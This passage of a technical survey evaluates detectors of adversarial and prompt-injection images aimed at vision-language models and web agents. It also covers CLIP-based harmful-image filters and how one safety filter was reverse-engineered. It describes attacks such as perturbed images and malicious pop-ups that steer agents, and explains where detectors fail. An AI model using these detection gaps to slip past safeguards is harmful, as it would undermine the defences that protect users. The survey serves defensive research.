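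Kernel density estimates how crowded the space around an embedding is, and attacked embeddings should lie in emptier places. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) compares the distances $r_1, \dots, r_k$ to the $k$ nearest clean embeddings with the largest of them, $r_{\max}$:

$$\mathrm{LID} = \frac{k}{\log(r_{\max}/r_1) + \dots + \log(r_{\max}/r_k)}.$$

An embedding with neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4 has a LID of 1.4. With neighbours at 3, 3.5 and 4, the LID is 7.1. The second pattern, with no close neighbours and several at about the same distance, is typical of an embedding far from most others.

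Hasanebrahimi and colleagues tested the four measures on a version of CLIP built on ResNet-50, an older type of image network. On ImageNet photographs with perturbations of up to 8/255, the measures had AUROCs between 0.966 and 0.997. But these attacks were designed to cause a large shift in CLIP's own embedding.

An attack can leave a much weaker trace when it targets a later stage of the model. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also tested ALBEF, a model that merges image and text in an extra encoder. When they attacked its image embedding, the nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of 0.986 on ImageNet. When they attacked the merged representation instead, it fell to 0.519, barely better than guessing. The AUROC for Mahalanobis distance fell less, from 0.999 to 0.814. LLaVA also processes CLIP's output further, so an attack on its final answer may leave less of a trace in the image embedding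 than an attack on the embedding itself.

The theory behind GeoDetect starts from the observation that clean embeddings vary a lot in a few directions and very little in the rest. Under simplifying assumptions, Hasanebrahimi and colleagues derive the attacked version of a clean embedding $z$ as

$$z' = \lambda(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} z,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of clean embeddings and $\lambda$ is a positive constant. In a direction with variance $\sigma^2$, this multiplies the coordinate by $\lambda/(\sigma^2 + \lambda)$. With $\lambda = 1$, a coordinate with variance 9 shrinks to a tenth, and one with variance 0.01 keeps 99% of its value. The embedding (3, 0.1) becomes (0.3, 0.099), and the second coordinate's share of the squared length rises from 0.1% to about 10%. The attacked embedding thus has relatively more of its length in directions that clean embeddings hardly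 use. Measurements on the ResNet-50 CLIP agree with this.

The theory also concludes that attacked embeddings are further, on average, from randomly chosen clean ones than clean embeddings are from each other. Being off the surface near which clean embeddings lie doesn't guarantee this. Suppose clean embeddings are spread evenly along a line 200 units long. A clean embedding at one end is on average 100 units from the others, but an attacked one that is one unit above the middle is on average only about 50 units from them. The measured AUROCs are therefore stronger evidence for distance-based detection than the proof is.

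### What happens when the image changes slightly

An attacked image's embedding also moves unusually when the detector alters the image and encodes it again. In *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) cropped, blurred, compressed and otherwise altered each image, and recorded how its embedding moved. The alterations moved a clean image's embedding in different directions, but kept moving an attacked image's embedding in roughly the same direction. A likely reason is that most alterations destroy part of the perturbation, so the embedding moves back towards where it was before the attack.

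They measure this by comparing each movement with the average movement. If $f_0$ is the original embedding and $f_1, \dots, f_k$ are those of the altered copies, the score is

$$S = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\cos\left(f_i - f_0,\; \bar d\,\right), \qquad \bar d = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(f_i - f_0).$$

Three movements in similar directions, (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), score 0.87, while three in scattered directions, (1, 0), (−0.8, 0.6) and (0, −1), score 0.15. On ImageNet, with PGD attacks of up to 4/255 on ViT-B/32, the scores of clean and attacked images formed two clearly separate groups.

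*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) found that weak random noise moved the embeddings of attacked images less than those of clean images, which it calls "false stability", while stronger noise moved them more. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) found the same reversal across several types of noise, attack sizes and datasets, but not in encoders trained to resist perturbations. It attributes the reversal to attacks pushing embeddings into a small, fragile region outside the normal range, and strong noise pushing them back out.

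These tests all require extra passes through the encoder, so a head that gets only one embedding per image cannot use them.

### Where in the encoder the change appears

In early linear-probing experiments on CLIP-based classifiers, perturbing an image changed the probes' responses mainly in the later layers. A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts a simple concept, such as "yellow" or "sphere", from one layer's output. The experimenters perturbed a photograph of a lemon until the classifier labeled it a tomato. In the last layer, the response for an oval shape fell and the response for a sphere rose. In the first layer and a middle one, the response for a sphere did not change. When they perturbed a lemon until the classifier labeled it a banana, the response for yellow stayed the same throughout, as expected for two yellow fruits.

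These results were preliminary and came from only a few images, and the experimenters were not sure their probes measured the concepts they were named after. The probes also tracked meaning, which an attack may change only late in the network. A faint low-level trace could appear earlier, which would explain why Wan and Yang's detector missed fewer attacks when it also used layers 4 and 8.

In *Backdoor as Probe* (September 2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues ran 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked images through CLIP ViT-B/16 and measured each image's response along one direction inside the network. The two groups overlapped heavily, which seems at first to contradict the idea that attacks leave a clear trace. The attacked images stood out only after they edited the model's weights as part of a defence.

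The overlap is much less surprising given how they chose the direction. They started from an arbitrary text prompt, such as "a white teapot", and kept only the part of its embedding that lay in 32 directions where clean images produce little response. They wanted a direction in which an added signal would be easy to see, and had no reason to expect that direction to separate the images before the edit.

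Their equations also imply that the signal was already there. Let $h$ be the activations that enter the edited weights, and let $\hat t$ be a unit vector based on the average difference between attacked and clean activations. With the settings Wang and colleagues used,

$$\text{new response} = \text{old response} + 8\,(\hat t \cdot h).$$

The old responses overlapped, so the separation must come mainly from $\hat t \cdot h$. The edit does not change $h$, and $\hat t \cdot h is a weighted sum of the entries of $h$, so a linear head with $\hat t$ as its weights could have separated the images in the original model. These activations come from layer 6 of 12, so the result does not show how much of the signal remains in the pooled vector. It does mean that overlap along one direction is weak evidence against a trace in the embedding as a whole.

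### Could the head be learning something else?

Even if the embedding contains a trace of the attack, a trained head may rely on an easier cue instead. Researchers call this shortcut learning. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on images in which several cues predicted the label equally well. The networks relied more on simple cues such as colour.

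Detectors of AI-generated images have repeatedly learned to rely on differences in how the image files were prepared. In some datasets, every real photograph is a JPEG and every generated picture is saved in a lossless format, so a detector can do well just by recognising JPEG compression. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) showed that detectors trained on GenImage, a large public benchmark, had learned from compression and image size. Removing these differences from the data improved two detectors' performance on pictures from unfamiliar generators by more than 11 percentage points.

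The same thing can easily happen with perturbed images. Researchers often store them losslessly because JPEG compression would damage the perturbation, while ordinary photographs are usually JPEGs.

Shortcuts of this kind probably don't explain the results of Krakover and colleagues or Hasanebrahimi and colleagues. Both groups made their attacked images from the clean images in the same test, so the two classes had the same subjects and sources. Most of their scores also come from clean images and a fixed formula, which gives little opportunity to learn a difference between collections.

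The most direct way to check a trained head is to score the clean originals of the malicious images. If the head flags them too, it has learned to recognize the images' source rather than the attack. To prevent this, a developer can convert all clean images to one size and format, perturb half of them, and save both halves in the same lossless format. Compressing all the images after the perturbation instead would also remove part of it, so a drop in accuracy could mean either that the head had relied on a shortcut or that the attack had become fainter.

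When the originals are not available, researchers can at least report results separately by file type. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) did this by testing its detector on real and generated images that were all uncompressed. Such checks only cover shortcuts that researchers already know about. *How Noise Benefits AI-generated Image Detection* (2025) warns that detectors can still overfit to unknown shortcuts after the images have been matched in content and frequency, so researchers also need to test on images from a new source.

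Even a detector trained on perfectly matched pairs can mistake random noise for an attack, so this needs a separate control. The developer adds random noise as strong as the perturbations to clean images and compares their scores with those of attacked images. A classifier that flags noisy and attacked images equally often has learned to measure noise, and it will probably raise false alarms on grainy photographs taken at night.

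## How accurate is it on images like those it was trained on?

An embedding detector works best when the attacks and pictures are of the same kind as those in its training set and the attacker targets the encoder that the detector uses. Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested their detector under these conditions in October 2026, and its AUROC was above 0.95 in 41 of 45 tests.

### Similarity to 70 text prompts

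The target model was CLIP, which can classify pictures without further training. It compares a picture's embedding with the embeddings of captions such as "a photo of a ship", one for each class, and picks the closest. The attacker had CLIP's weights and altered each picture to make CLIP pick a wrong class. The detector used the same CLIP model's response to the altered picture.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far used PGD, CW, AutoAttack, MI-FGSM and a flow attack. MI-FGSM works like BIM but carries momentum from one step to the next, and the flow attack bends the picture slightly. PGD, MI-FGSM and AutoAttack could change each colour value by up to about 10/255 on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, and just under 8/255 on STL-10. These limits are well above the 3/255 that Wan and Yang allowed, and larger perturbations are generally easier to detect. CIFAR-10 and STL-10 have ten classes each, and all three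 datasets contain small pictures, 32 to 96 pixels on a side.

The detector's 43 features summarise the picture's similarity to 70 prompts in seven categories:

- Twenty-eight are simple statistics. For each category, they give the total positive similarity, the average, the standard deviation and the maximum.
- Two describe how the total is shared among the categories: its entropy, which is highest when all shares are equal, and the gap between the two largest shares.
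- Eight come from a graph that links each prompt to the prompts closest in meaning. They measure whether linked prompts get similar responses.
- Two are squared Mahalanobis distances from the responses of clean images, one for each of the picture's two strongest categories.
- Two measure how far the embedding and the similarities move when the picture is slightly shifted, blurred or changed in contrast.
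- One is the length of the embedding. By the paper's own definition this is always 1, because the embedding has already been normalised, so it can't help.

One of the graph features adds up the squared differences between linked prompts:

$$E = \sum_{\text{linked } i,j} A_{ij}\,(s_i - s_j)^2,$$

where $s_i$ is the picture's similarity to prompt $i$ and $A_{ij}$ is the strength of the link. If two prompts with a link of 0.9 have similarities of 0.25 and 0.24, they add 0.00009 to the sum. If the similarities are 0.25 and 0.15, they add a hundred times as much.

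The categories' shares often differ only slightly. For one CIFAR-10 picture in Vashagh and Razavi-Far's paper, the entropy is 1.923, close to the 1.946 that seven equal shares would give. The neural network therefore has to find a pattern across many small deviations.

Each detector was trained and tested on one combination of dataset, encoder and attack. AUROC ranged from 0.910 to 0.9995. All four results below 0.95 came from ViT-B/32 on Tiny-ImageNet, and ViT-B/32 scored lowest of the three encoders for every dataset and attack. ViT-B/32 divides the image into squares with four times the area of those in ViT-B/16, so it may lose more fine detail, but the encoders could also differ in how they were trained.

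The classifier easily detected even CW attacks, with an AUROC of at least 0.975 on CIFAR-10 and STL-10. A4D, the ten-prompt detector, scored only 0.63 to 0.86 on CW. But A4D wasn't trained on attacked images, and the attacks it was tested on targeted other models. Vashagh and Razavi-Far also set CW to change each image well beyond the point where CLIP's answer changes, which takes a larger perturbation.

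### A simpler rival

CLIP's confidence in its answer is a signal that requires much less extra computation, since a system that classifies pictures with CLIP already calculates it. The table compares the two signals on Tiny-ImageNet, with the higher AUROC of each pair in bold.

| Attack | ViT-B/16: profile | ViT-B/16: confidence | ViT-B/32: profile | ViT-B/32: confidence | ConvNeXt: profile | ConvNeXt: confidence |
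|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.9815 | **0.9942** | **0.9465** | 0.8942 | **0.9897** | 0.8987 |
| MI-FGSM | 0.9977 | **0.9988** | **0.9465** | 0.9361 | **0.9995** | 0.9495 |
| CW | 0.9952 | **0.9998** | 0.9168 | **0.9950** | **0.9940** | 0.9877 |
| Flow | **0.9968** | 0.9945 | **0.9917** | 0.9031 | **0.9937** | 0.6805 |
| AutoAttack | 0.9987 | **0.9996** | 0.9104 | **0.9699** | **0.9983** | 0.9527 |

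On the dataset with 200 classes, confidence scored higher in six of the 15 comparisons, including four of the five on ViT-B/16. It never scored higher on the two datasets with ten classes, where its AUROC on CW was only 0.58 to 0.74. The number of classes may explain the difference. CW was set to make CLIP favor a wrong class by a clear margin. CLIP probably seldom favors one class that strongly on a clean image when there are 200 classes, but often does when there are ten.

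The 43 features give more consistent results across datasets, but they aren't always worth the extra effort, so it makes sense to test plain confidence first when building such a detector.

### Which features matter

Vashagh and Razavi-Far retrained the detector with some groups of features removed, using CIFAR-10, ViT-B/16 and PGD.

| Features | Count | AUROC | TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories only | 30 | 0.947 | 74.10% |
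| Categories, clean-image distance | 32 | 0.953 | 76.45% |
| Categories, graph | 38 | 0.967 | 83.95% |
| Categories, graph, clean-image distance | 40 | 0.972 | 86.55% |
| Categories, stability | 32 | 0.978 | 88.25% |
| Categories, graph, stability | 40 | 0.986 | 92.20% |
| All | 43 | 0.987 | 92.85% |

The two stability numbers, which measure how the response changes when the picture is altered slightly, improve detection more than the eight graph numbers do. Adding them reduces the share of attacks missed at this FPR from 13.45% to 7.15%, but it lengthens the running time because they require three extra passes through the encoder.

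### Why a high AUROC can hide many misses

The TPRs vary much more than the AUROCs. From the weakest version of the detector to the strongest, AUROC rises by four percentage points and TPR by almost 19. AUROC is the average TPR over all FPRs from 0 to 100%, so the range below 0.1% can add at most 0.001 to it. A detector that caught no malicious images at FPRs below 0.1% and all of them at higher FPRs would still have an AUROC of 0.999.

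A simple model shows what to expect in more ordinary cases. Suppose that the scores of benign and malicious images follow two bell curves of equal width, with averages $d$ standard deviations apart. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \text{TPR} = \Phi\!\left(d - \Phi^{-1}(1 - \text{FPR})\right),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $t$. Under this model, each AUROC corresponds to the following TPRs:

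| AUROC | TPR at 5% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.910 | 60% | 33% | 12% |
| 0.950 | 75% | 50% | 22% |
| 0.987 | 93% | 79% | 52% |
| 0.9995 | 99.9% | 99% | 94% |

At an FPR of 5%, the model closely matches the TPRs that Vashagh and Razavi-Far measured for their detector. It predicts 93.4% for the full detector, where they measured 92.85%, and 73.9% for the categories alone, where they measured 74.10%. If the model is also accurate at lower FPRs, the full detector would miss nearly half of all attacks at an FPR of 0.1%.

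Real scores don't always follow bell curves, so the only reliable way to find the TPR at a low FPR is to measure it. Wan and Yang did so with 100,000 benign test images. They adapted the local intrinsic dimensionality score of Hasanebrahimi and colleagues to ViT-B/32 and set its threshold for an FPR of at most 0.1%. At that threshold, the score detected only 22.3% of PGD attacks, although the same kind of score had an AUROC of at least 0.966 in the original tests on CLIP. The original tests used another version of CLIP and perturbations of up to 8/255, compared with 3/255 in Wan and Yang's test, so the strict threshold is only part of the reason for the difference.

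Wan and Yang's own detector is the best evidence that the approach can work at a low FPR. On the same images, it missed one PGD attack out of 3,066 and raised 27 false alarms, an FPR of 0.027%. TTP, the strongest existing method they tried, caught 95.56% of the attacks with 89 false alarms. It adds padding around the picture and checks how CLIP's response changes.

Their detector does well partly because its training concentrates on the benign images that are hardest to tell from attacks. Before each round of training, the software finds the 1% of benign training images with the highest scores. Two of the three heads then add a penalty for each pairing of such an image $b$ with an attack $a$:

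$$\log\left(1 + e^{\,1 + s(b) - s(a)}\right).$$

The penalty is 0.13 if the benign image scores 2 and the attack scores 5, but 1.31 if both score 2. So the head learns most from the few benign images that would otherwise force the operator to raise the threshold.

The support vector machine that checks each alarm also helps. Across ten retrainings, it removed 61.9% of the false alarms, while the average number of missed attacks rose only from 1.6 to 1.8. If a benign image scores higher than an attack, no threshold on that score can clear the benign image and still catch the attack, but another classifier may be able to separate them.

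All of these attacks targeted CLIP's own classification, so the results may not carry over to attacks on a language model's final answer.

### Comparing an image with a few known attacks

A detector can also work from a handful of known attacks, without a trained classifier head. DE-FIVE, which Zhong and colleagues presented in June 2026, does this for vision-language models. The tests described here used LLaVA-1.6, whose image encoder is a version of CLIP.

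The software makes 50 copies of the image, masks a random 99% of each, and subtracts the original embedding from the average embedding of the copies:

$$r(x) = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50} f(m_i(x)) - f(x).$$

Here $f$ is the encoder and $m_i$ is the $i$-th random mask. The score is the cosine similarity between $r(x)$ and the average $r$ of the known malicious images. The masks hide 99% of the image, so the masked copies' average embedding is probably much the same for every image. If so, the score mainly measures whether the image's embedding differs from that of a nearly blank picture in the same direction as the embeddings of known malicious images do.

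Zhong and colleagues tested injected instructions using perturbed images that steered one aspect of the model's answer: its language, political slant, formality or sentiment, or whether it included spam. The average AUROC was 0.922 with 32 known attacks as examples and 0.947 with 64, when it ranged from 0.908 for language to 0.989 for political slant. On jailbreak images, the AUROC was 0.929 with 32 examples and 0.950 with 64. VLMGuard, an earlier method that trains a classifier on a large amount of unlabelled data, scored 0.929 on injected instructions and 0.943 on jailbreaks. Matching it with a few dozen examples is useful because a defender who discovers a new attack will usually have only a few copies of it.

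The test of injected instructions used 300 malicious images but only 25 benign ones. One benign image scoring above every attack would lower the AUROC by four percentage points, which is more than the gain from doubling the number of examples. The test also can't measure an FPR between zero and 4%, so it gives almost no information about how the detector would perform at a 1% FPR. The jailbreak test, with 200 benign images, is more reliable.

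The full version of DE-FIVE adds a second score, computed from the image's Fourier transform, which separates coarse structure from fine detail. It combines the two scores as

$$S = \alpha\,S_{\text{Fourier}} + (1 - \alpha)\,S_{\text{embedding}}.$$

Zhong and colleagues chose $\alpha = 0.2$ for injected instructions and $\alpha = 0.1$ for jailbreaks because these values gave the best AUROCs, 0.954 and 0.952. An operator doesn't know in advance which kind of attack will arrive, but $\alpha = 0.1$ works for both. Its AUROC on injected instructions is 0.950, so the tuning inflated the results only slightly. Equal weights would have been worse than leaving out the Fourier score on both kinds of attack.

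### Filters for harmful pictures

Content moderators have used detectors of this design since at least 2022 to find pictures that are harmful in themselves, which is closer to what CLIP was trained to do.

Q16, an early example, is named after a question in a standard form for documenting datasets. *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets* (2022) presents it as a way to find inappropriate images in large collections such as ImageNet. Its classifier consists of two vectors in CLIP's text space, one for acceptable images and one for unacceptable ones. Its developers fitted these vectors to a dataset of people's moral judgements. Q16 gives each image the label of the closer vector.

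The image generator Stable Diffusion came with a safety checker that requires no trained head. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked out from its code how the checker operates. It compares each generated image's embedding with the embeddings of 17 phrases and blocks the image if any similarity exceeds that phrase's threshold. Three other phrases, all describing children, make those thresholds stricter. The developers released the phrases only as vectors, but Rando and colleagues recovered 15 of the 17 exactly by testing lists of words. All 17 concerned sexual content, so the checker did not screen for violence. It also blocked eight of 15 harmless pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but none when "Joe Biden" or "a man" replaced his name in the prompt.

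OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes a filter that checked every picture the generator produced for nudity and sexual content, using a trained head on a frozen CLIP encoder. At first, OpenAI labelled each training picture by whether a text filter had flagged its prompt, but many flagged prompts had produced harmless pictures. Adjusting the training settings and relabelling the pictures with the help of a Microsoft image classifier cut the false positive rate on one test set from 22.3% to 9.6%, while the true positive rate fell from 88.9% to 87.4%.

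Small offensive areas in otherwise harmless pictures were harder to detect. The original filter caught one of 64 difficult images of this kind. OpenAI then made training images by pasting an offensive picture over 20% of a harmless one. It also pasted harmless pictures in the same way and labelled the results benign, so that the head would not just learn to recognise pasting. The final filter caught 41 of the 64, and 50 when it scored three overlapping crops of each image and kept the highest score. Pop-ups and Malicious Image Patches also cover only part of the screen, so the same training method might help detect them.

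The final filter had an AUROC of 0.956 on the main test set, but at the chosen threshold it caught 88.1% of offensive images and wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless ones.

*UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) compared several of these filters on about 10,000 real and AI-generated images. It used the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the TPR and the share of flagged images that are harmful. A dash means the filter does not cover the category.

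| Filter | Built on | Sexual | Shocking | Violence | Hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion checker | CLIP | 0.785 | – | – | – |
| MultiHeaded | CLIP | 0.757 | 0.749 | 0.426 | 0.292 |
| LAION's NSFW detector | CLIP | 0.738 | – | – | – |
| Q16 | CLIP | – | 0.784 | 0.648 | 0.533 |
| NudeNet | Image network trained from scratch | 0.624 | – | – | – |
| GPT-4V | Vision-language model | 0.847 | 0.839 | 0.738 | 0.423 |

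The CLIP filters came fairly close to GPT-4V on sexual and shocking images, at a tiny fraction of the cost. GPT-4V took 50 minutes and about $20 to check 1,000 images. Both the CLIP filters and GPT-4V had difficulty with hateful images. Q16 missed 30.6% of them and wrongly flagged 16.6% of the harmless images in that category, while GPT-4V missed 14.4% and wrongly flagged 42.5%. Part of the difficulty is that the human annotators agreed only moderately on the labels.

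Larger models have done better in more recent tests. *SafeVision* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model fine-tuned for moderation. It correctly classified 96.9% of a set of sexual images, compared with 85.2% for LAION's detector and 82.5% for MultiHeaded. On violent images it scored 87.7%, compared with 63.9% for Q16. Several filters scored zero on categories outside their training, which would be very unlikely if the sets contained many harmless images. The figures are therefore probably close to TPRs, with no matching FPRs.

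Xu and colleagues also found that their model ran faster than the CLIP filters, taking 65 milliseconds per image compared with 96 for LAION's detector and 562 for Q16. But a CLIP encoder needs only about 6 milliseconds on an A100, so most of the time in those two filters was probably due to inefficient software. A well-built embedding detector should be much faster than Xu's model.

A CLIP filter can also work without training examples. In *Zero-Shot Defense Against Toxic Images via Inherent Multimodal Alignment in LVLMs*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) wrote five descriptions for each of seven harmful categories and a neutral one. Their method, SafeCLIP, multiplies each cosine similarity by 100 before converting it into a probability, so small differences in similarity become large differences in probability. For example, if an image's similarity is 0.25 to a harmful description and 0.24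 to a neutral one, the harmful category gets a probability of 73%, ignoring the other categories. SafeCLIP flags an image when a harmful category exceeds 60%, and then instructs the vision-language model to refuse if the image is harmful.

With SafeCLIP, LLaVA-1.5 avoided a harmful response to 66.9% of harmful images, with a false positive rate of 3.2%. Its success rate ranged from 55.5% for alcohol to 87.2% for pornography. Without SafeCLIP, the model almost never refused. These figures understate or overstate the detector's accuracy, because the model can ignore the instruction or refuse for other reasons.

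Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, checked filters against human labels on 400 generated images. Two older CLIP filters, the Stable Diffusion checker and MultiHeaded, matched the labels on 59.0% and 73.5% of the images, while OpenAI's current hosted moderation service matched them on 89.2%. The CLIP filters' narrow training data and limited categories may explain this gap as much as CLIP itself does.

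Researchers still use Q16 to compare the safety of image generators. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.943 between the safety scores that Q16 and GPT-4o gave to different generator settings. In *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Q16 ranked the competing methods in the same order as the two filters used in training. Each of these scores is an average over many images, so a filter can rank generators correctly even if it is too inaccurate to block individual images reliably.

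## Does it recognise attacks it was not trained on?

An embedding detector can fail badly on pictures and attacks that differ from its training data, even if the attacker does nothing to evade it. This difference is called distribution shift. The detector in *WAInjectBench* was trained on everyday photographs and caught only 2.9% of attacks when tested on web pages.

### A photograph detector on web pages

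The simple detector described earlier, a logistic regression on CLIP ViT-B/32 embeddings, was trained on 2,000 images from COCO and JailGuard. The benchmark's developers tested it on 2,022 malicious and 948 benign images of the kind that web agents process. Some are single product photos, and the rest are screenshots of whole pages.

| Source | What the image contains | Images | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
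| VWA-Adv | A product photo with a faint perturbation | 298 | 26 (8.7%) |
| VWA-Adv | A page that shows such a photo | 283 | 0 |
| EIA | A page with an added element that asks for the user's data | 496 | 0 |
| Pop-up | A page with a malicious pop-up | 216 | 0 |
| WASP | A forum or code-sharing page with a malicious post | 84 | 0 |
| WebInject | A page with faint perturbations | 500 | 11 (2.2%) |
| VPI | A page with a malicious pop-up, email or message | 145 | 21 (14.5%) |
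| Benign | A product photo | 226 | 2 (0.9%) |
| Benign | An ordinary page | 722 | 1 (0.1%) |

In total, the detector flagged 58 malicious images and three benign ones, for a TPR of 2.9% and an FPR of 0.3%. It missed all 300 Pop-up and WASP screenshots, although both attacks put readable text on the page and CLIP can recognise text in images to some extent. It did somewhat better on the perturbed product photos, which are the images most like its training data.

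A lower threshold would not have helped much, because the detector's AUROC was only 0.605. It would have caught 3.8% of attacks at an FPR of 0.5%, 6.3% at 1%, and 13.9% at 5%. At a 5% FPR, the detector would raise 25 false alarms a day for an agent that takes 500 daily screenshots, and it would still miss six attacks out of seven.

The attackers had designed their images to mislead web agents, and the benchmark's developers did not optimise any attack against the detectors. The detector failed because the benign images, the attacks and the models that the attacks targeted all differed from those in training.

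The training images seem to have been a bigger problem than the classifier's simplicity. The developers also fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on the same 2,000 images, and its AUROC was 0.606, practically the same as the logistic regression's.

### How a shift breaks a linear head

A shift can move the scores of all images together, which is easy to fix, or it can make attacked images hard to tell from benign ones, a harder problem to fix.

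Suppose that going from photographs to screenshots moves every embedding by $\Delta$, and that an attack moves an image's embedding by a further $a$. If $z$ is the embedding before either change, the head's logits for a benign and an attacked screenshot are

$$w \cdot z + b + w \cdot \Delta \qquad \text{and} \qquad w \cdot z + b + w \cdot \Delta + w \cdot a.$$

A toy head with $w = (5, 1)$ is trained on an attack that moves embeddings by $a = (0.4, 0)$, which raises the logit by 2. If screenshots differ from photographs by $\Delta = (-0.6, 0)$, their logits are 3 lower, so the head may miss even the attack it was trained on. But attacked screenshots still score 2 points higher than their clean versions, so the operator can fix the problem by setting a new threshold on benign screenshots.

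A new threshold does not help if the attack moves embeddings in a different direction. With $a = (0, 0.4)$, the logit rises by only 0.4, which ordinary variation between images can easily hide. With $a = (-0.2, 0.4)$, it falls by 0.6, and the attacked image scores as more benign than the clean one. The low AUROC in *WAInjectBench* suggests that most of the web attacks barely moved the embeddings in the direction the head learned.

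### Retraining on web attacks

The benchmark's developers tried to fix this by training on web images. They retrained the head on half of the images from one web attack and half of the benign web images, then tested it on the remaining images of every attack. The retrained heads often got better at detecting the attack they were trained on. Some also got better at detecting other attacks. For example, a head trained on EIA flagged more of the WASP and VPI screenshots. But most of the retrained heads raised many false alarms.

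| Web attack used in training | Benign photos flagged | Benign screenshots flagged |
|---|---|---|
| VWA-Adv, photos | 12.4% | 0% |
| VWA-Adv, screenshots | 0% | 20.2% |
| Pop-up | 0% | 13.6% |
| EIA | 0% | 10.8% |
| WASP | 0% | 3.0% |
| VPI | 0% | 1.9% |
| WebInject | 0% | 0% |

These false alarms probably occur because CLIP gives some attacked pages almost the same embeddings as clean ones. A VWA-Adv screenshot differs from an ordinary shopping page only by a faint perturbation in one product photo, and shrinking the screenshot to CLIP's input size removes much of that perturbation. A head that labels such pages malicious will also flag many clean pages. Unfamiliar benign images can't explain the false alarms, because the head had trained on benign images from the same collection.

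The false alarms also make it hard to judge how much the head learned about other attacks. A head that flags 11% of ordinary pages would probably flag about 11% of WASP pages even if it had learned nothing about WASP. Among the heads trained on attacked screenshots, the three with the fewest false alarms (WASP, VPI and WebInject) did poorly on attacks they were not trained on. Comparing all the heads at the same FPR would show whether the EIA head learned something more general or just flags more pages of every kind.

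Even these FPRs may understate the rate on new websites. The 722 benign screenshots show only 361 pages, each captured once unmarked and once with numbered boxes around the clickable elements. If the developers split the screenshots at random, the training set contained the other version of many test pages.

### From one attack algorithm to another

Vashagh and Razavi-Far got much better results with their 43-feature detector. They trained it on PGD attacks alone and tested it on four other attacks, using three datasets and three CLIP encoders. The AUROC ranged from 0.901 to 0.998 across the 36 combinations. The table compares the averages with those of detectors trained and tested on the same attack.

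| Attack in the test | Trained on the same attack | Trained on PGD |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 0.984 | 0.968 |
| MI-FGSM | 0.978 | 0.950 |
| CW | 0.981 | 0.945 |
| Flow | 0.996 | 0.928 |

The losses are smallest for the attacks most like PGD. MI-FGSM and AutoAttack cap the change to each colour value at the same level as PGD. On Tiny-ImageNet, Vashagh and Razavi-Far also replaced the standard AutoAttack with a simpler version that takes 20 small steps, much like PGD. The highest of the 36 results comes from this simpler version, so it is weak evidence that the detector recognises new kinds of attack.

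The detector's performance dropped most on the flow attack, which bends the picture slightly instead of adding noise. Flow was the easiest attack to detect for a detector trained on it, and the hardest for one trained on PGD. AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.928. If scores follow two bell curves of equal width, that corresponds to a fall in TPR from about 92% to about 40% at a strict threshold (an FPR of 1%).

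These results do not contradict those of *WAInjectBench*, because Vashagh and Razavi-Far changed only the attack algorithm. Their training and test images came from the same dataset. Every attack was meant to make CLIP choose a wrong class and targeted the same encoder that the detector used. In *WAInjectBench*, the type of image, the attacker's goal and the target model all changed at once.

Neither test can show which of these changes reduces detection performance the most. One way to find out would be to run PGD against CLIP on screenshots, then test a head trained on PGD photographs on the resulting images. If the AUROC stayed high, the type of image would not be the main problem. Vashagh and Razavi-Far leave distribution shift in real use to future work.

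### Learning only from benign examples

A detector trained only on benign examples can't become too specialised in one attack. *JailDAM* (Nian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a detector for jailbreaks that hide a harmful request in the layout or text of a picture. The detector checks the user's text as well as the image.

JailDAM starts from written descriptions of harm instead of examples of attacks. Nian and colleagues gave GPT-4o a list of content policies and had it write 40 short concepts for each harmful category. For privacy violations, these included "data breaches" and "tracking pixels". CLIP turns the concepts into vectors, which form the detector's memory. For an input with embedding $e$ and a memory matrix $P$ with one concept per row, the detector computes

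$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{e P^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

where $d$ is the length of the embedding. The softmax turns the similarities into positive shares that add up to 1, so $Z$ describes how the input's similarity is spread over the harmful concepts. The detector does this for the image and for the text, and joins the results.

JailDAM trains an autoencoder, a small network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on the $Z$ of benign inputs. The autoencoder should reconstruct unusual patterns less accurately, so JailDAM uses the reconstruction error as its score. During use, JailDAM also replaces rarely used concepts with the part of a new input that the existing concepts do not capture.

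Nian and colleagues tested JailDAM on three collections of jailbreaks, with benign examples from a dataset called MM-Vet. The overall AUROC was 0.955. Without memory updates, AUROC fell from 0.947 to 0.904 on MM-SafetyBench, from 0.945 to 0.838 on FigStep (which presents harmful requests as pictures of text), and from 0.873 to 0.853 on JailBreakV-28K. The size of the last drop is uncertain because JailDAM's AUROC on JailBreakV-28K is 0.947 in the main results, not 0.873.

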